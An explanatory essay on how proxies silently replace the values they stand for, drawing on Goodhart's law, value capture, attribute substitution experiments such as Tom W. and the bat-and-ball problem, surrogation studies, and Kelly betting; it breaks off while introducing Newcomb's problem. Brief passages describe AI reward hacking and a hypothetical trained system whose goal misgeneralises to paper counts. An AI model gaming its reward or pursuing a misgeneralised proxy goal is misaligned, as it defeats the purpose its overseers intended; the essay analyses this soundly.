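# How a proxy silently replaces the value it stood for, and how to check

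## What counts as silently replacing a value with a proxy

People and organisations that pursue something valuable usually guide their decisions by something simpler that goes along with it. The *target* is the value, quantity or concept that a decision or system was meant to serve. A *proxy* is something simpler that correlates with the target, or covers part of it, and that somebody uses in its place. Schools want educated pupils and look at test scores. Governments want people to fare well and look at gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces. Both examples come from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper on when maximising a proxy does harm.

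Using a proxy is not a mistake in itself. Neth points out that it lets people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Problems start with *optimisation*, which means choosing among options, or adjusting a system, to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. A head teacher who picks the textbook with the best expected test results is optimising, and so is an engineer who tunes a program until its score stops rising. Both optimise the quantity that somebody wrote down or measured, which is often the proxy.

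*Silent substitution* happens when people come to choose by the proxy while they still describe their aim as the target, and nobody has decided on the change. Several fields have studied parts of this under their own names. Economists speak of Goodhart's law. AI researchers speak of reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward or test in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Philosophers have "value capture", which Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines widely enough to include people who adopt a ready-made metric as their value knowingly and gladly. Silent substitution is narrower, and it has three marks:

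1. People still describe the aim in the target's terms. Ask the members of a department what they are after and they answer "good research".
2. Where proxy and target give different verdicts, choices go with the proxy, and keep doing so. A real or imagined case of this sort is a *separating case*. What matters is how people would choose in one, so a substitution can be complete long before any separating case turns up.
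3. Nobody decided on the change. Somebody may well have decided to start using the proxy. What never took place is a decision to let it replace the target.

Nguyen tells of a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends who both wore step counters. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps counted for more than art or friendship. The anecdote is second-hand, but the missing decision is easy to recognise. Nguyen does not report how the friends would have described their own aims, so the first mark may not apply to them.

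### A department that counts papers

Neth gives the example of a university department that wants research success but maximises its number of publications. Some invented figures show how this substitution can go unnoticed. Suppose research success is the number of papers times their average significance, and the department has three plans for the coming year.

| Plan | Papers | Average significance | Research success |
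|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Plan B has more papers than plan A and more success, so counting papers ranks those two correctly. It ranks B and C incorrectly. C has twice as many papers as B, but its success is only 12 against B's 30, because its papers have one fifth the average significance. Twelve papers would beat plan B at any average significance above 2.5, so counting papers is a decent rule over a fair range of cases, which is why people adopt it.

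Suppose an outsider reads ten years of the department's decisions, and every option in those years was like A or B, with varying numbers of papers but always a significance of 5. Success is then five times the number of papers, so the plan with the most papers also has the most success. A department that cares about success and one that only counts papers would make the same choice every year. Because each choice is equally probable under both hypotheses, an outsider who began at even odds between them would still be at even odds, however many years of such decisions they read. Asking the department what it wants doesn't help, since members of either kind of department would answer "research success". The members themselves can't tell much better than the outsider if their past choices are all they have to go on.

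Real records are messier than this. At some point in the ten years, the department may have chosen between six papers of significance 4 (success 24) and five papers of significance 5 (success 25). That is technically a separating case, but the difference in success is so small that a wrong choice could be explained as a mistake in judging significance. Plan C is informative because the two verdicts on it differ widely. It can also tell us something as a thought experiment, although the department would then be predicting its behaviour rather than demonstrating it.

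If the department now follows plan A and switches to plan C, its success falls from 20 to 12. Optimising the proxy has made things worse by the standard of the target. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call this *proxy failure* in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, and add that the failure is often only partial. Whether it happens depends partly on the starting point. A department now producing two papers of significance 5, for a success of 10, would gain slightly from plan C, though it would forgo most of what plan B offers. So silent substitution does not always end in proxy failure, and it does no harm while the options all resemble A and B.

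### Three kinds of proxy

Neth describes the state of the world as a list of features, each with a number attached, and sorts proxies by how they treat those features.

A *subset proxy* depends on only k of the n features that the target depends on, where k is smaller than n. The paper count is a subset proxy because it depends on one of two features. Neth concentrates on subset proxies because they arise easily when measurement is limited, since people include the features that are easy to measure and leave out the rest.

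A proxy can also include all the right features but combine them with *a simpler formula*. In Neth's example, the true value is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so people use x + y. Suppose a book is worth three articles, but a committee gives one point for each book or article. A candidate with 2 books and 6 articles gets 8 points, and one with 4 books and 3 articles gets 7. With the right weights, they get 12 and 15, so the order reverses. This kind of proxy is harder to catch than a subset proxy, because a committee member who checks the list of features will find nothing missing.

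A *merely correlated proxy* shares no features with the target. People care about the target x but use the proxy y because they believe the two go together. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The target is a short total commute time. A designer might reward average speed, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. The researchers plotted the two for cars that followed a common model of human driving and found a clear correlation.

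Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this by defining a proxy as a quantity that correlates positively with the target over the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", an ordinary way of behaving that serves as the reference. The definition doesn't limit how far proxy and target may diverge in situations the base policy never reaches. The department's records have the same gap, since they contain nothing like plan C. The definition also covers more than Neth's third kind. A paper count would qualify because it correlates with success over a run of plans like A and B, even though the number of papers is itself part of what the department wants. The definition excludes quantities that were never plausible stand-ins, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the exact opposite of what one wants a hacked proxy, even though rewarding it also makes things worse.

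### What is easily mistaken for it

The practice most similar to silent replacement is *controlled use of a proxy*, which means using a proxy knowingly and revising or dropping it in light of the target. Nguyen gives the example of someone who wants to feel capable and at ease in their body, finds that too vague to act on, and aims at a daily step count instead. After some months they ask whether they feel and move better. They may then keep the step count, add other goals to it or give it up. Day to day, this person acts just like someone whose idea of health has shrunk to steps. The difference shows in how they review the step count, or in whether they review it at all. Nguyen also reports hearing from many people who began in the controlled way and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. If that is common, a department's memory of adopting its paper count cautiously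 is poor evidence about how it uses the count now.

Noisy measurement leaves people's aim unchanged, but it can also look like substitution because people pick the option with the best score and get less than they hoped for. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model it as M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M the measurement. Selecting for a high M means selecting partly for a high G and partly for lucky errors, so the chosen items tend to disappoint. If true quality and error are both normally distributed with the same spread, and the errors average zero, then items that measure ten points above average are, on average, only five points better than average in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. One way to distinguish noise from substitution is to offer a more accurate reading for free.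 Someone who is after quality will want it, but someone who is after the score has no use for it and may prefer not to see it.

People are also entitled to change their minds about what they value. Nguyen began rock climbing by trying to work up the standard scale of difficulty, was miserable, and switched to the goal of climbing elegant routes with as much control as possible. He knew what he was giving up and why. Similarly, a department could vote to aim for more publications, perhaps because its students need practice in publishing. That might be a bad decision, but it would not be a silent replacement as long as the department also stopped describing its aim as research success in the old sense.

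Knowing manipulation does not count as silent replacement. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher alters grades, which raises the measure without improving learning. The teacher knows the difference and relies on other people not knowing it. Open-eyed compliance is a milder case. Nguyen allows that law school administrators who changed their schools to suit a magazine's rankings may have done so under pressure from donors and applicants, with their own values unchanged. Manipulation and silent replacement can still occur in the same school. If the head mistakes the altered grades for learning and hands out praise and money accordingly, the head has silently replaced learning with grades, even though the teacher has not.

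Goodhart's law covers several of these cases. Its popular wording, which John and colleagues use, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the proxy people aim at, not the value behind it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that he expected statistical regularities to collapse once someone put pressure on them for purposes of control. Neither wording covers whether anyone notices, and nor does the more careful definition by Manheim and Garrabrant, for whom a Goodhart effect is a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy. The teacher with the altered grades knowingly produces such an effect. Conversely, a department that has only ever had plans like A and B to choose from may have completely replaced success with paper count, though no relationship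 has collapsed yet.

### Where the swap enters

A proxy can replace a value within a single judgement. A referee has to say how important a paper is, finds that hard, and instead answers the easier question of how well known its authors are. Management researchers call a habit of this kind surrogation, which *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* describes as treating measures as though they were the objectives they imperfectly represent. In two experiments reported in *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that managers use measures as stand-ins for the strategy behind them.

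A swap in the meaning of a word lasts longer, because it settles many judgements in advance. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may sincerely say throughout a career that truth, wisdom and understanding are what count, but come to judge an article's success by its citation rate or the rank of the journal. Nguyen also draws on a study of prospective law students by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. According to them, most of the students came to care directly about the magazine rankings. Nguyen's interpretation is that the students wanted the "best" school and used the rankings to decide what "best" meant. People in this position are sincere about their values, so asking them what they value would not reveal the substitution. This is why the first mark of silent substitution is such weak evidence on its own.

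When an objective is written down, anyone could in principle find the swap by reading it. Laidlaw and colleagues describe writing a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, for a self-driving car. It would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else, and many of these are hard to measure and have to be weighed against each other. The engineer settles for what the sensors can measure and probably knows that the formula is an approximation, so the use of the proxy is still controlled. The replacement becomes silent when the formula is passed to colleagues as "driving quality" without the engineer's caveats.

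Finally, the swap can arise in what a trained system learns. Sometimes the reward function is learned. People rate samples of behaviour, and a statistical model fitted to the ratings scores later behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues note that such models often fail on behaviour unlike the samples. The swap can also occur when the objective is right in every detail. Suppose programmers train a system to rank research plans, with the correct success figure attached to every training example, and all the examples resemble A and B. A system that ranks by paper count alone gets every comparison right, so nothing in training corrects it. It then puts plan C first when shown it. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Nobody chose the paper count in this case, and a reviewer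 who checked the written objective line by line would find no error.

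## Noticing when people's judgement has switched to the measure

People can swap one quantity for another within seconds, while answering a single question. Psychologists call this *attribute substitution*. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012; first printed in 2002) defines it explicitly, and Kahneman (2018) repeats the definition in the text of his Nobel lecture. Someone sets out to judge a *target attribute*, such as the share of long-distance relationships that end within a year, but instead assesses a *heuristic attribute*, something related that comes to mind more readily, such as how easily they can recall couples who split up quickly.

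When a referee judges a paper by its authors' fame, no value for the paper's importance comes to mind, but an impression of fame comes easily. The referee turns that impression into a mark on the scale for importance, so that "very famous" becomes "very important". The referee could then check the mark with slower, deliberate thinking, which Kahneman calls System 2, but often accepts it because fame has something to do with importance and the answer came with a feeling of confidence. Kahneman therefore counts such an error as two failures, since quick, automatic thinking (his System 1) produced the wrong answer and deliberate thinking didn't correct it.

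In an experiment published in 1973, Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested whether people do this. They wrote a character sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is clever, tidy, fond of corny puns and not much interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told them that the sketch dated from Tom's time in high school and was based on personality tests of dubious validity.

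Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to make Tom resemble students in the smaller fields. On a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), the correlation between resemblance and estimated field size was −0.65. The sketch was nearly worthless as evidence, so people judging probability should have relied mostly on field size, and their rankings should have correlated negatively with resemblance. Instead, the correlation between judged probability and resemblance was 0.97.

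The experimenters built a case in which resemblance and probability gave different answers, and people's judgements of probability followed resemblance, the proxy. Different people ranked by resemblance and by probability, so nobody could copy one list from the other. The 0.97 is a correlation across nine average rankings, so it describes the group and doesn't show how many individuals substituted resemblance for probability. Kahneman points out that the averages differed widely from field to field, which could only happen if individuals largely agreed.

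The students probably didn't judge Tom W. by similarity just because they took "likely" to mean "similar", though Kahneman accepts that people sometimes read a question this way. In another study, people's judgements of a basketball team's chances correlated at 0.99 with its relative strength, which may be a sensible reading of that question. The evidence against this explanation for Tom W. comes from a related experiment. Participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice, and 89% of those who ranked statements by probability put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That order can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman offered only those two options, the error rate fell sharply among people with statistical training. These people evidently knew that probability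 differs from resemblance, but didn't think of it when they ranked the longer list.

People can also substitute their answer to an earlier question for the judgement they are asked to make. In a 1988 survey by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, college students reported how happy they were with life and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers had almost no correlation when the happiness question came first, but a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question stirs up a feeling about one part of life, which is still there when students judge their life as a whole.

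### Whether people notice the swap

In Kahneman's account, attribute substitution is silent, meaning that people know which question they are trying to answer but don't notice that they have answered a different one. Much of the research on this claim uses one puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. On the substitution account, people have dropped the words "more than the ball" and solved an easier puzzle in which the bat costs $1.

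De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, used an easier puzzle of that form as a comparison. A magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, and the magazine costs $2. The researchers had 248 psychology undergraduates solve both puzzles in random order and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Only 21% solved the bat-and-ball puzzle, and 99.5% of the others gave the predicted answer, 10 cents. On the comparison puzzle, 98% were right. The students who answered 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the comparison. The choice of puzzle accounted for roughly 23% of the variation in confidence, once stable differences between people are set aside (partial eta squared = 0.23). The researchers conclude that people who make the swap are not completely oblivious to it and sense that their answer is questionable.

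Machalani, Gallant and colleagues directly replicated the study in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (2020) and found the same drop in confidence among 264 students at McGill University. The effect size, calculated from their test statistic, is about 0.22, very close to the original. But half of the McGill students solved the puzzle, compared with a fifth in the original study. The researchers suggest that some had seen this type of question before, perhaps when preparing for a graduate admissions test. They also doubt whether a self-reported percentage measures confidence properly, and whether confidence measures awareness of the swap.

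I think that last doubt is the important one to pursue, because a student can feel unsure of "10 cents" without realizing they answered a different question.

Szollosi, Bago and colleagues, in *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem* (2017), looked for other sources of the lowered confidence. They found that it varied with how people had checked their answer and how hard they thought the problem was. In both experiments, the students who got the puzzle right were about equally confident on both versions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But those students may have checked their answers and so regained any confidence they had lost because of the wording.

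Studies of other reasoning tasks have narrowed the claim further. *Conflict detection* is when people slow down or lose confidence because their quick answer clashes with something else, which De Neys and colleagues take to be a sense of the correct rule. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025), a study of arguments whose conclusions do not follow, reports that the clash is more likely to be between two quick answers, with logic playing no part. In *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026), the share of people who showed signs of conflict fell as the tasks became more complex, with little consistency across tasks. Judging whether a department's research is succeeding is harder than any of these tasks, so unease is an unreliable warning that people's judgement has switched to the measure.

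Noticing a mistake also doesn't always lead people to correct it. Kahneman held that people who notice the discrepancy either adjust their answer or give it up, but Frederick, who had helped to define attribute substitution, later found evidence against this. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat and ball problem, and found that people often kept the wrong answer however they were prompted to reflect further. Many kept it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a summary of the work by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents after the experimenters told them it was wrong. Byrd adds that people often know how they reached that answer, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. So people can know the steps they took and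 still not notice that those steps answer a different question.

### Managers who treat the measure as the strategy

Unlike someone solving a short puzzle, a manager may work with the same measure for years and has no right answer to check the strategy behind it against. Choi and colleagues used attribute substitution to predict when managers would slip into surrogation, which means acting as though the measure were the strategy. They predicted that surrogation would be strongest when a manager's pay depended on a single measure of the strategy and weaker when it depended on several, and their two experiments supported this. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes conflict, and to resolve the conflict a manager must think about what they are all supposed to represent.

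*Surrogation*, a study of the roles of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even with no pay attached to it. This makes it less likely that the previous result is entirely due to people knowingly following an incentive, as when a manager chases a customer satisfaction score for a bonus while knowing that the score is not the same as satisfied customers. The study also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping measure and strategy apart, as one would expect if the habit is a form of attribute substitution. A firm that abolishes a bonus but leaves the score on everybody's screen has therefore removed only part of the cause.

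The team behind the pay experiments also studied managers who help to set the strategy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they report that managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. They found no such effect from deliberating about the strategy, although deliberation is a large part of choosing one. This surprised the researchers, and it is hard to explain purely by what comes to mind, because deliberating should bring the strategy to mind about as well as choosing does. Something like commitment may explain the difference, and the researchers mention managers' "buy-in".

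They conclude that taking part in choosing the strategy appears to be both necessary and sufficient for reducing surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong if it covers every possible remedy, because their earlier experiments found that using several measures also reduced it. The narrower conclusion is still useful to a firm, because a meeting where managers discuss a strategy that somebody else has already picked may do little to keep them from confusing the strategy with its measures.

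### Value capture and the law school rankings

Experiments of this kind observe people as they judge, while Nguyen studies what happens when a measure has a lasting influence on what someone pursues. He defines value capture by three conditions: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or quantified one; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in the area concerned.

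Capture can be *wholesale*, as when someone enters a career for joy, comes to care only about money, and says so. In *application capture*, the person keeps the stated value but uses the metric to judge whether they have met it, as when an academic professes to seek truth but judges articles by citations. Application capture is the form that fits silent substitution, because the stated value doesn't change.

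Nguyen's main case is the *US News & World Report* law school rankings, which Espeland and Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate law, activism or service to underrepresented groups. Applicants read about these missions, talked to people and visited schools, and the differences pushed them to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula gives most weight to the grades and test scores of entering students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that served a poor local community got no credit for doing so. It fell in the rankings and received fewer donations and applications as a result. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since given up their original missions.

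Their finding that most applicants came to care directly about rank rests on online discussions. People who discuss law schools online may well care more about rankings than those who don't, so "most" could be too high for applicants in general. Some students also had good reason to follow the rankings, since employers do. Nguyen gives the example of one such student, who wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a well-ranked school would give her influence, so she looks for a compromise between rank and training in activism. She may turn down a place at a slightly higher-ranked school that would teach her nothing about activism, while a captured student would accept it.

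Some applicants had no settled idea of what they wanted before they saw the ranking. Nguyen counts these cases as value capture too, since the applicants used the ranking instead of working out what they wanted. These cases are especially hard for an observer to recognise, because there is no earlier value to compare with the present one.

People do not seem to need money or pressure to start judging by a measure instead of the value it stands for. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the index published it with a long report and a plain warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Prestige may have been enough of a reward, but the episode still resembles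 the laboratory finding that a measure can replace the value in people's judgement merely by being present.

Nguyen offers several reasons why people are drawn to numbers in this way. People tend to trust what they can process easily, and a ranking is easy to process. This is attribute substitution again, because people judge how easy something is to understand instead of whether it is true. People also enjoy pursuing clear goals, as they do in games, and with a shared metric they don't have to explain to others what they care about.

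### Whether someone who values the metric has lost anything

Suppose a law student now cares only about rank, and gets into a top school. By her own standards she has done well, and it is hard to see what she has lost. It is even harder if she wanted the change, like people who buy a step counter hoping to start caring about their step count. Nguyen takes this objection seriously and avoids two easy answers. He does not complain that captured values come from outside, because most people first get their values from parents, friends and teachers. He also does not rest his case on lost autonomy, since capture can be voluntary and can even help people overcome a weak will.

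His answer, the *tailoring argument*, starts from how people come to have values that suit them. He follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people try out goals by living under them. A new teacher takes on the goals of the profession for a while and finds the work absorbing or dull. These reactions are evidence of how well the goals suit the teacher, and people who adjust their goals in response tend to live better. Someone who has adopted a metric as it stands no longer makes such adjustments. The student can't alter the ranking formula, so she is likely to end up with a goal that suits her less well than one she might have worked out herself, even if she consented to it. Nguyen compares this to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where one agrees to all the terms without any say over them.

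He thinks a better ranking wouldn't solve this, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, and that uniformity makes them a poor fit for one person's life. His example is the hide, an old English unit for the amount of land that would support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so it tracked what mattered to the family. But only local people could say how large one was, so a distant government had to use acres.

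The tailoring argument relies on a standard outside the student's present values, namely how well her life goes, including how it feels to live it. Someone who thinks only present values count can reject that standard. But few people are indifferent to being bored and miserable, so most would recognise the loss when it came. The argument also concerns only what is likely. Some students will thrive on pursuing rank, and Nguyen grants that capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks.

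The objection is much weaker against application capture. The academic who judges articles by citations still professes to care about understanding, and does worse by that standard whenever citations lead them away from it. An objector could reply that the academic no longer means it. One way to check is to show the academic that their most-cited article rests on a mistake and has misled its readers. If they are dismayed for the readers' sake, they still care about understanding.

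### Signs to look for, and what helps

An observer can learn little from people's enthusiasm, because those whose values have been captured, in Nguyen's sense, can be energetic and wholehearted. What people say they value is also weak evidence, so it is better to ask them how they know that a particular piece of work succeeded, and then what would persuade them that it had failed despite a good score.

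The Tom W. design also works outside the laboratory. A dean who suspects that a department judges research by counting papers could collect research plans whose order by number of papers would differ from their order by likely success. One group of staff would rank the plans by number of papers, and another by expected research success. If the two rankings match closely, the department is probably using the number of papers to judge success. The groups should be separate because, as Kahneman warns, asking the same people to consider both factors tells them that both matter.

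If seeing both factors together prompts people to think about both, a form that shows the number of papers beside their significance should help where a form with only one of them would not. Kahneman reviews several experiments in which similar cues worked. People made more use of background frequencies when told to think like statisticians, and brief training in the logic of sets improved performance on a simple version of the Linda problem. People were less likely to correct their judgements under time pressure or while doing a competing task.

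Reviewers should also write down their judgement of the work before they see its score. Kahneman expects people who correct a first impression to correct it too little, because the impression anchors them. The dating survey suggests that people can judge a broader question by whatever they last thought about.

Warnings and feedback have worked less well. Few people read the caveats on the Human Development Index, and many participants in the studies by Meyer and Frederick kept an answer they had just been told was wrong. Raoelison (2019) gave people feedback on their accuracy in bat-and-ball problems. They took longer and showed more signs of conflict, but their performance didn't improve significantly.

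The accounting experiments support giving managers a real part in choosing the strategy and, if their pay must depend on measures, tying it to several measures of that strategy. Adding measures helps only if they cover different things. A department that rewards papers, conference talks and book chapters has three counts instead of one, but none of them measures how good the work is.

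## Checking what is being maximised: examples from decision theory

Decision theorists study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Their standard advice is to maximise *expected utility*. For each option, the chooser gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The chooser then picks the option with the highest total. Because decision theorists write down what they are maximising, it should be easier to notice that a proxy has replaced the intended value than when a manager's goal is unwritten. The word "utility" makes this harder, because it sounds like a name for whatever the chooser cares about, but people use it for quite different quantities.

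### Money and what it is worth to the player

Early writers on probability worked with expected money, the average payout weighted by probability. According to Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, this average became a central idea through the letters Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654 as they tried to assess people's hopes fairly. Within a few years it had also become the rule that people choose the gamble with the greatest expected gain.

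In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli proposed a gamble, now called the St Petersburg game, that poses a problem for this rule. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If that happens on the Nth toss, the player receives 2ᴺ dollars. The probability of this is 1/2ᴺ, so each possible N adds one dollar to the expected payout. Since N has no upper limit, the expected payout is infinite, and a player who maximises expected money should pay any fee to play. Yet half of all games pay $2, and only one in 1,024 pays more than $1,024.

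In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli answered that people should consider how useful the money is to them. He supposed that the usefulness of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how many dollars someone already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. On this rule, a player who owns $1,000 should pay at most about $11 for the game, and a millionaire about $21. In this report's terms, the target is the money's usefulness to the player and the proxy is the amount of money. The two agree well enough when the stakes are small compared with the player's wealth.

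A defender of expected money can deny that the game shows any substitution, because no bank could cover unlimited payouts. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, insists that such games can't arise in practice, since every real payout has a limit. If the bank can pay at most 2²⁰ dollars, a little over a million, the expected payout drops from infinity to $21, which is not an absurd fee to play. Thorp makes the point to defend logarithmic utility, whose expected value also becomes infinite if the payouts grow fast enough.

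Peters gives an example in which the money rule and Bernoulli's rule lead to different choices, without assuming a bank with infinite money. A coin toss increases your wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% of your wealth, so you would accept the bet under the money rule, even though you might lose 40% of your house, car and savings. The expected logarithm of your wealth falls by about 0.05, so you would refuse the bet under Bernoulli's rule.

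This shows that the usefulness of money isn't always proportional to the amount, but it doesn't show that usefulness grows as the logarithm of the amount. Bernoulli also accepted a square root, proposed by the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, so defending the logarithm in particular requires a further reason.

### Long-run growth and the value of the final sum

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found such a reason in repeated betting. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results early over an unreliable wire and can bet at even money. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. Staking everything on each bet maximises expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and a gambler who keeps betting this way indefinitely will go broke with probability one.

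Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current capital and looks for the fastest growth in the long run. The growth rate per bet is

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f is 20%. The formula is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. In this game, then, a gambler who maximises growth makes the same choices as one who has logarithmic utility.

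A gambler whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, always prefers to be richer but is more averse to losses than Bernoulli's player. This gambler's best stake, f, solves 0.6/(1 + f)² = 0.4/(1 − f)² and is about 10%. The table compares the three stakes over 100 bets, starting from a wealth of 1. Sixty wins is the typical result, and the chance of 50 or fewer is a little under 3%.

| Utility | Stake | Average final wealth | After 60 wins | After 50 wins |
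|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | about 83 million | 0 | 0 |
| ln w | 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| −1/w | about 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 0.61 |

The economist Paul Samuelson suspected people of treating growth as if it were the expected utility of final wealth. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he granted that over a long sequence of bets, the growth-maximising strategy will almost certainly leave a gambler richer than another strategy would. But he rejected as a false corollary the claim that, with enough bets, the strategy must therefore have the highest expected utility, or close to it.

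For the gambler with utility −1/w, maximising growth does not maximise expected utility. This gambler wants the expected value of 1/w to be as low as possible, and each bet multiplies it by a number that depends on the stake. At a 20% stake, which maximises growth, the number is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. At 10% it is about 0.99. So to this gambler, betting 20% is worth no more than not betting, however many bets there are, while 100 bets at 10% are worth as much as a certain 2.8-fold increase in wealth. More bets at the 20% stake make a bad outcome less likely, but they also allow worse ones. Samuelson made a similar point in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), warning that virtual certainty is not complete certainty and that the improbable loss may be very great.

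The case for maximising growth is still strong. Kelly showed that, with probability one, his gambler will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Samuelson conceded in a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, that such a gambler would almost surely beat someone who followed Samuelson's own taste for risk. Thorp adds that maximising growth gives the shortest expected time to reach a very large fixed sum.

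Kelly denied that his rule had anything to do with how the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly wrote that a gambler whose wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should maximise expected money instead. But he accepted that in a game with a set number of bets, the kind Samuelson's objection concerns, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke.

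Not every supporter of maximising growth has silently substituted it for another goal. Thorp agrees that the corollary is false. He openly chooses growth as a goal, recommends it to most institutional portfolio managers, and says that it won't suit investors with other goals. The economist Harry Markowitz went further, holding that people with certain other utilities act absurdly in a long enough game. Thorp quotes this view and rejects it as unreasonable. Ross (1999) reports that some have called any choice other than maximising growth irrational.

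Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly betting but thinks Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation of 700 favourable bets, each returning $1.14 per dollar on average, repeated 1,000 times from a starting wealth of $1,000. Median final wealth was $17,269 with Kelly stakes and $8,043 with half-sized stakes, while the worst results were $18 and $145 respectively. An investor can't choose between these without deciding how much the worst results matter, which is a question about utility.

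#### Peters's argument from time

Peters makes the opposite accusation, that utility has been standing in for growth. He calls a quantity *ergodic* if its average over a long time equals its expected value. Wealth in his coin game is not ergodic. Its expected value rises by 5% per toss, but a player who gets one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% per toss. Peters argues that the expected value averages over copies of the player who can never share their winnings. The growth rate is ergodic, so he thinks people should maximise that instead. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he had already argued that Bernoulli introduced a growth rate without realising it when he chose the logarithm.

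Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs no copies of anyone. A person facing a single choice can weigh outcomes by their probabilities although only one of them will happen. They also construct a separating case against growth. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds:

- Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving less than a cent.
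- Process B multiplies it by 10 in every round, except that each round carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000.

More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves the person with $10 million, and almost anyone would choose it. But B's average growth rate is lower, because the average gives so much weight to the tiny chance of disaster. The example is an equal problem for logarithmic utility, which also favours A. Peters's argument seems stronger if the rounds never end, since a person who keeps choosing B will then eventually meet disaster, but few people face choices like that.

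Experimental evidence doesn't settle this. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues had the same people choose among gambles over fixed sums and, separately, among gambles over fixed proportions of their wealth. Their choices fitted a nearly linear utility in the first setting and a nearly logarithmic one in the second, as Peters would predict. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, suggested that proportional gambles are harder to work out and that people are more cautious when the odds are unclear to them. Even if Peters is right about the cause, the result describes what people do and leaves open whether they should do it.

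### Good news and good effects

Everyone agrees on the probabilities in the coin games, but Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is about which probabilities a chooser should use. You face an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if they predicted you would take only that box.

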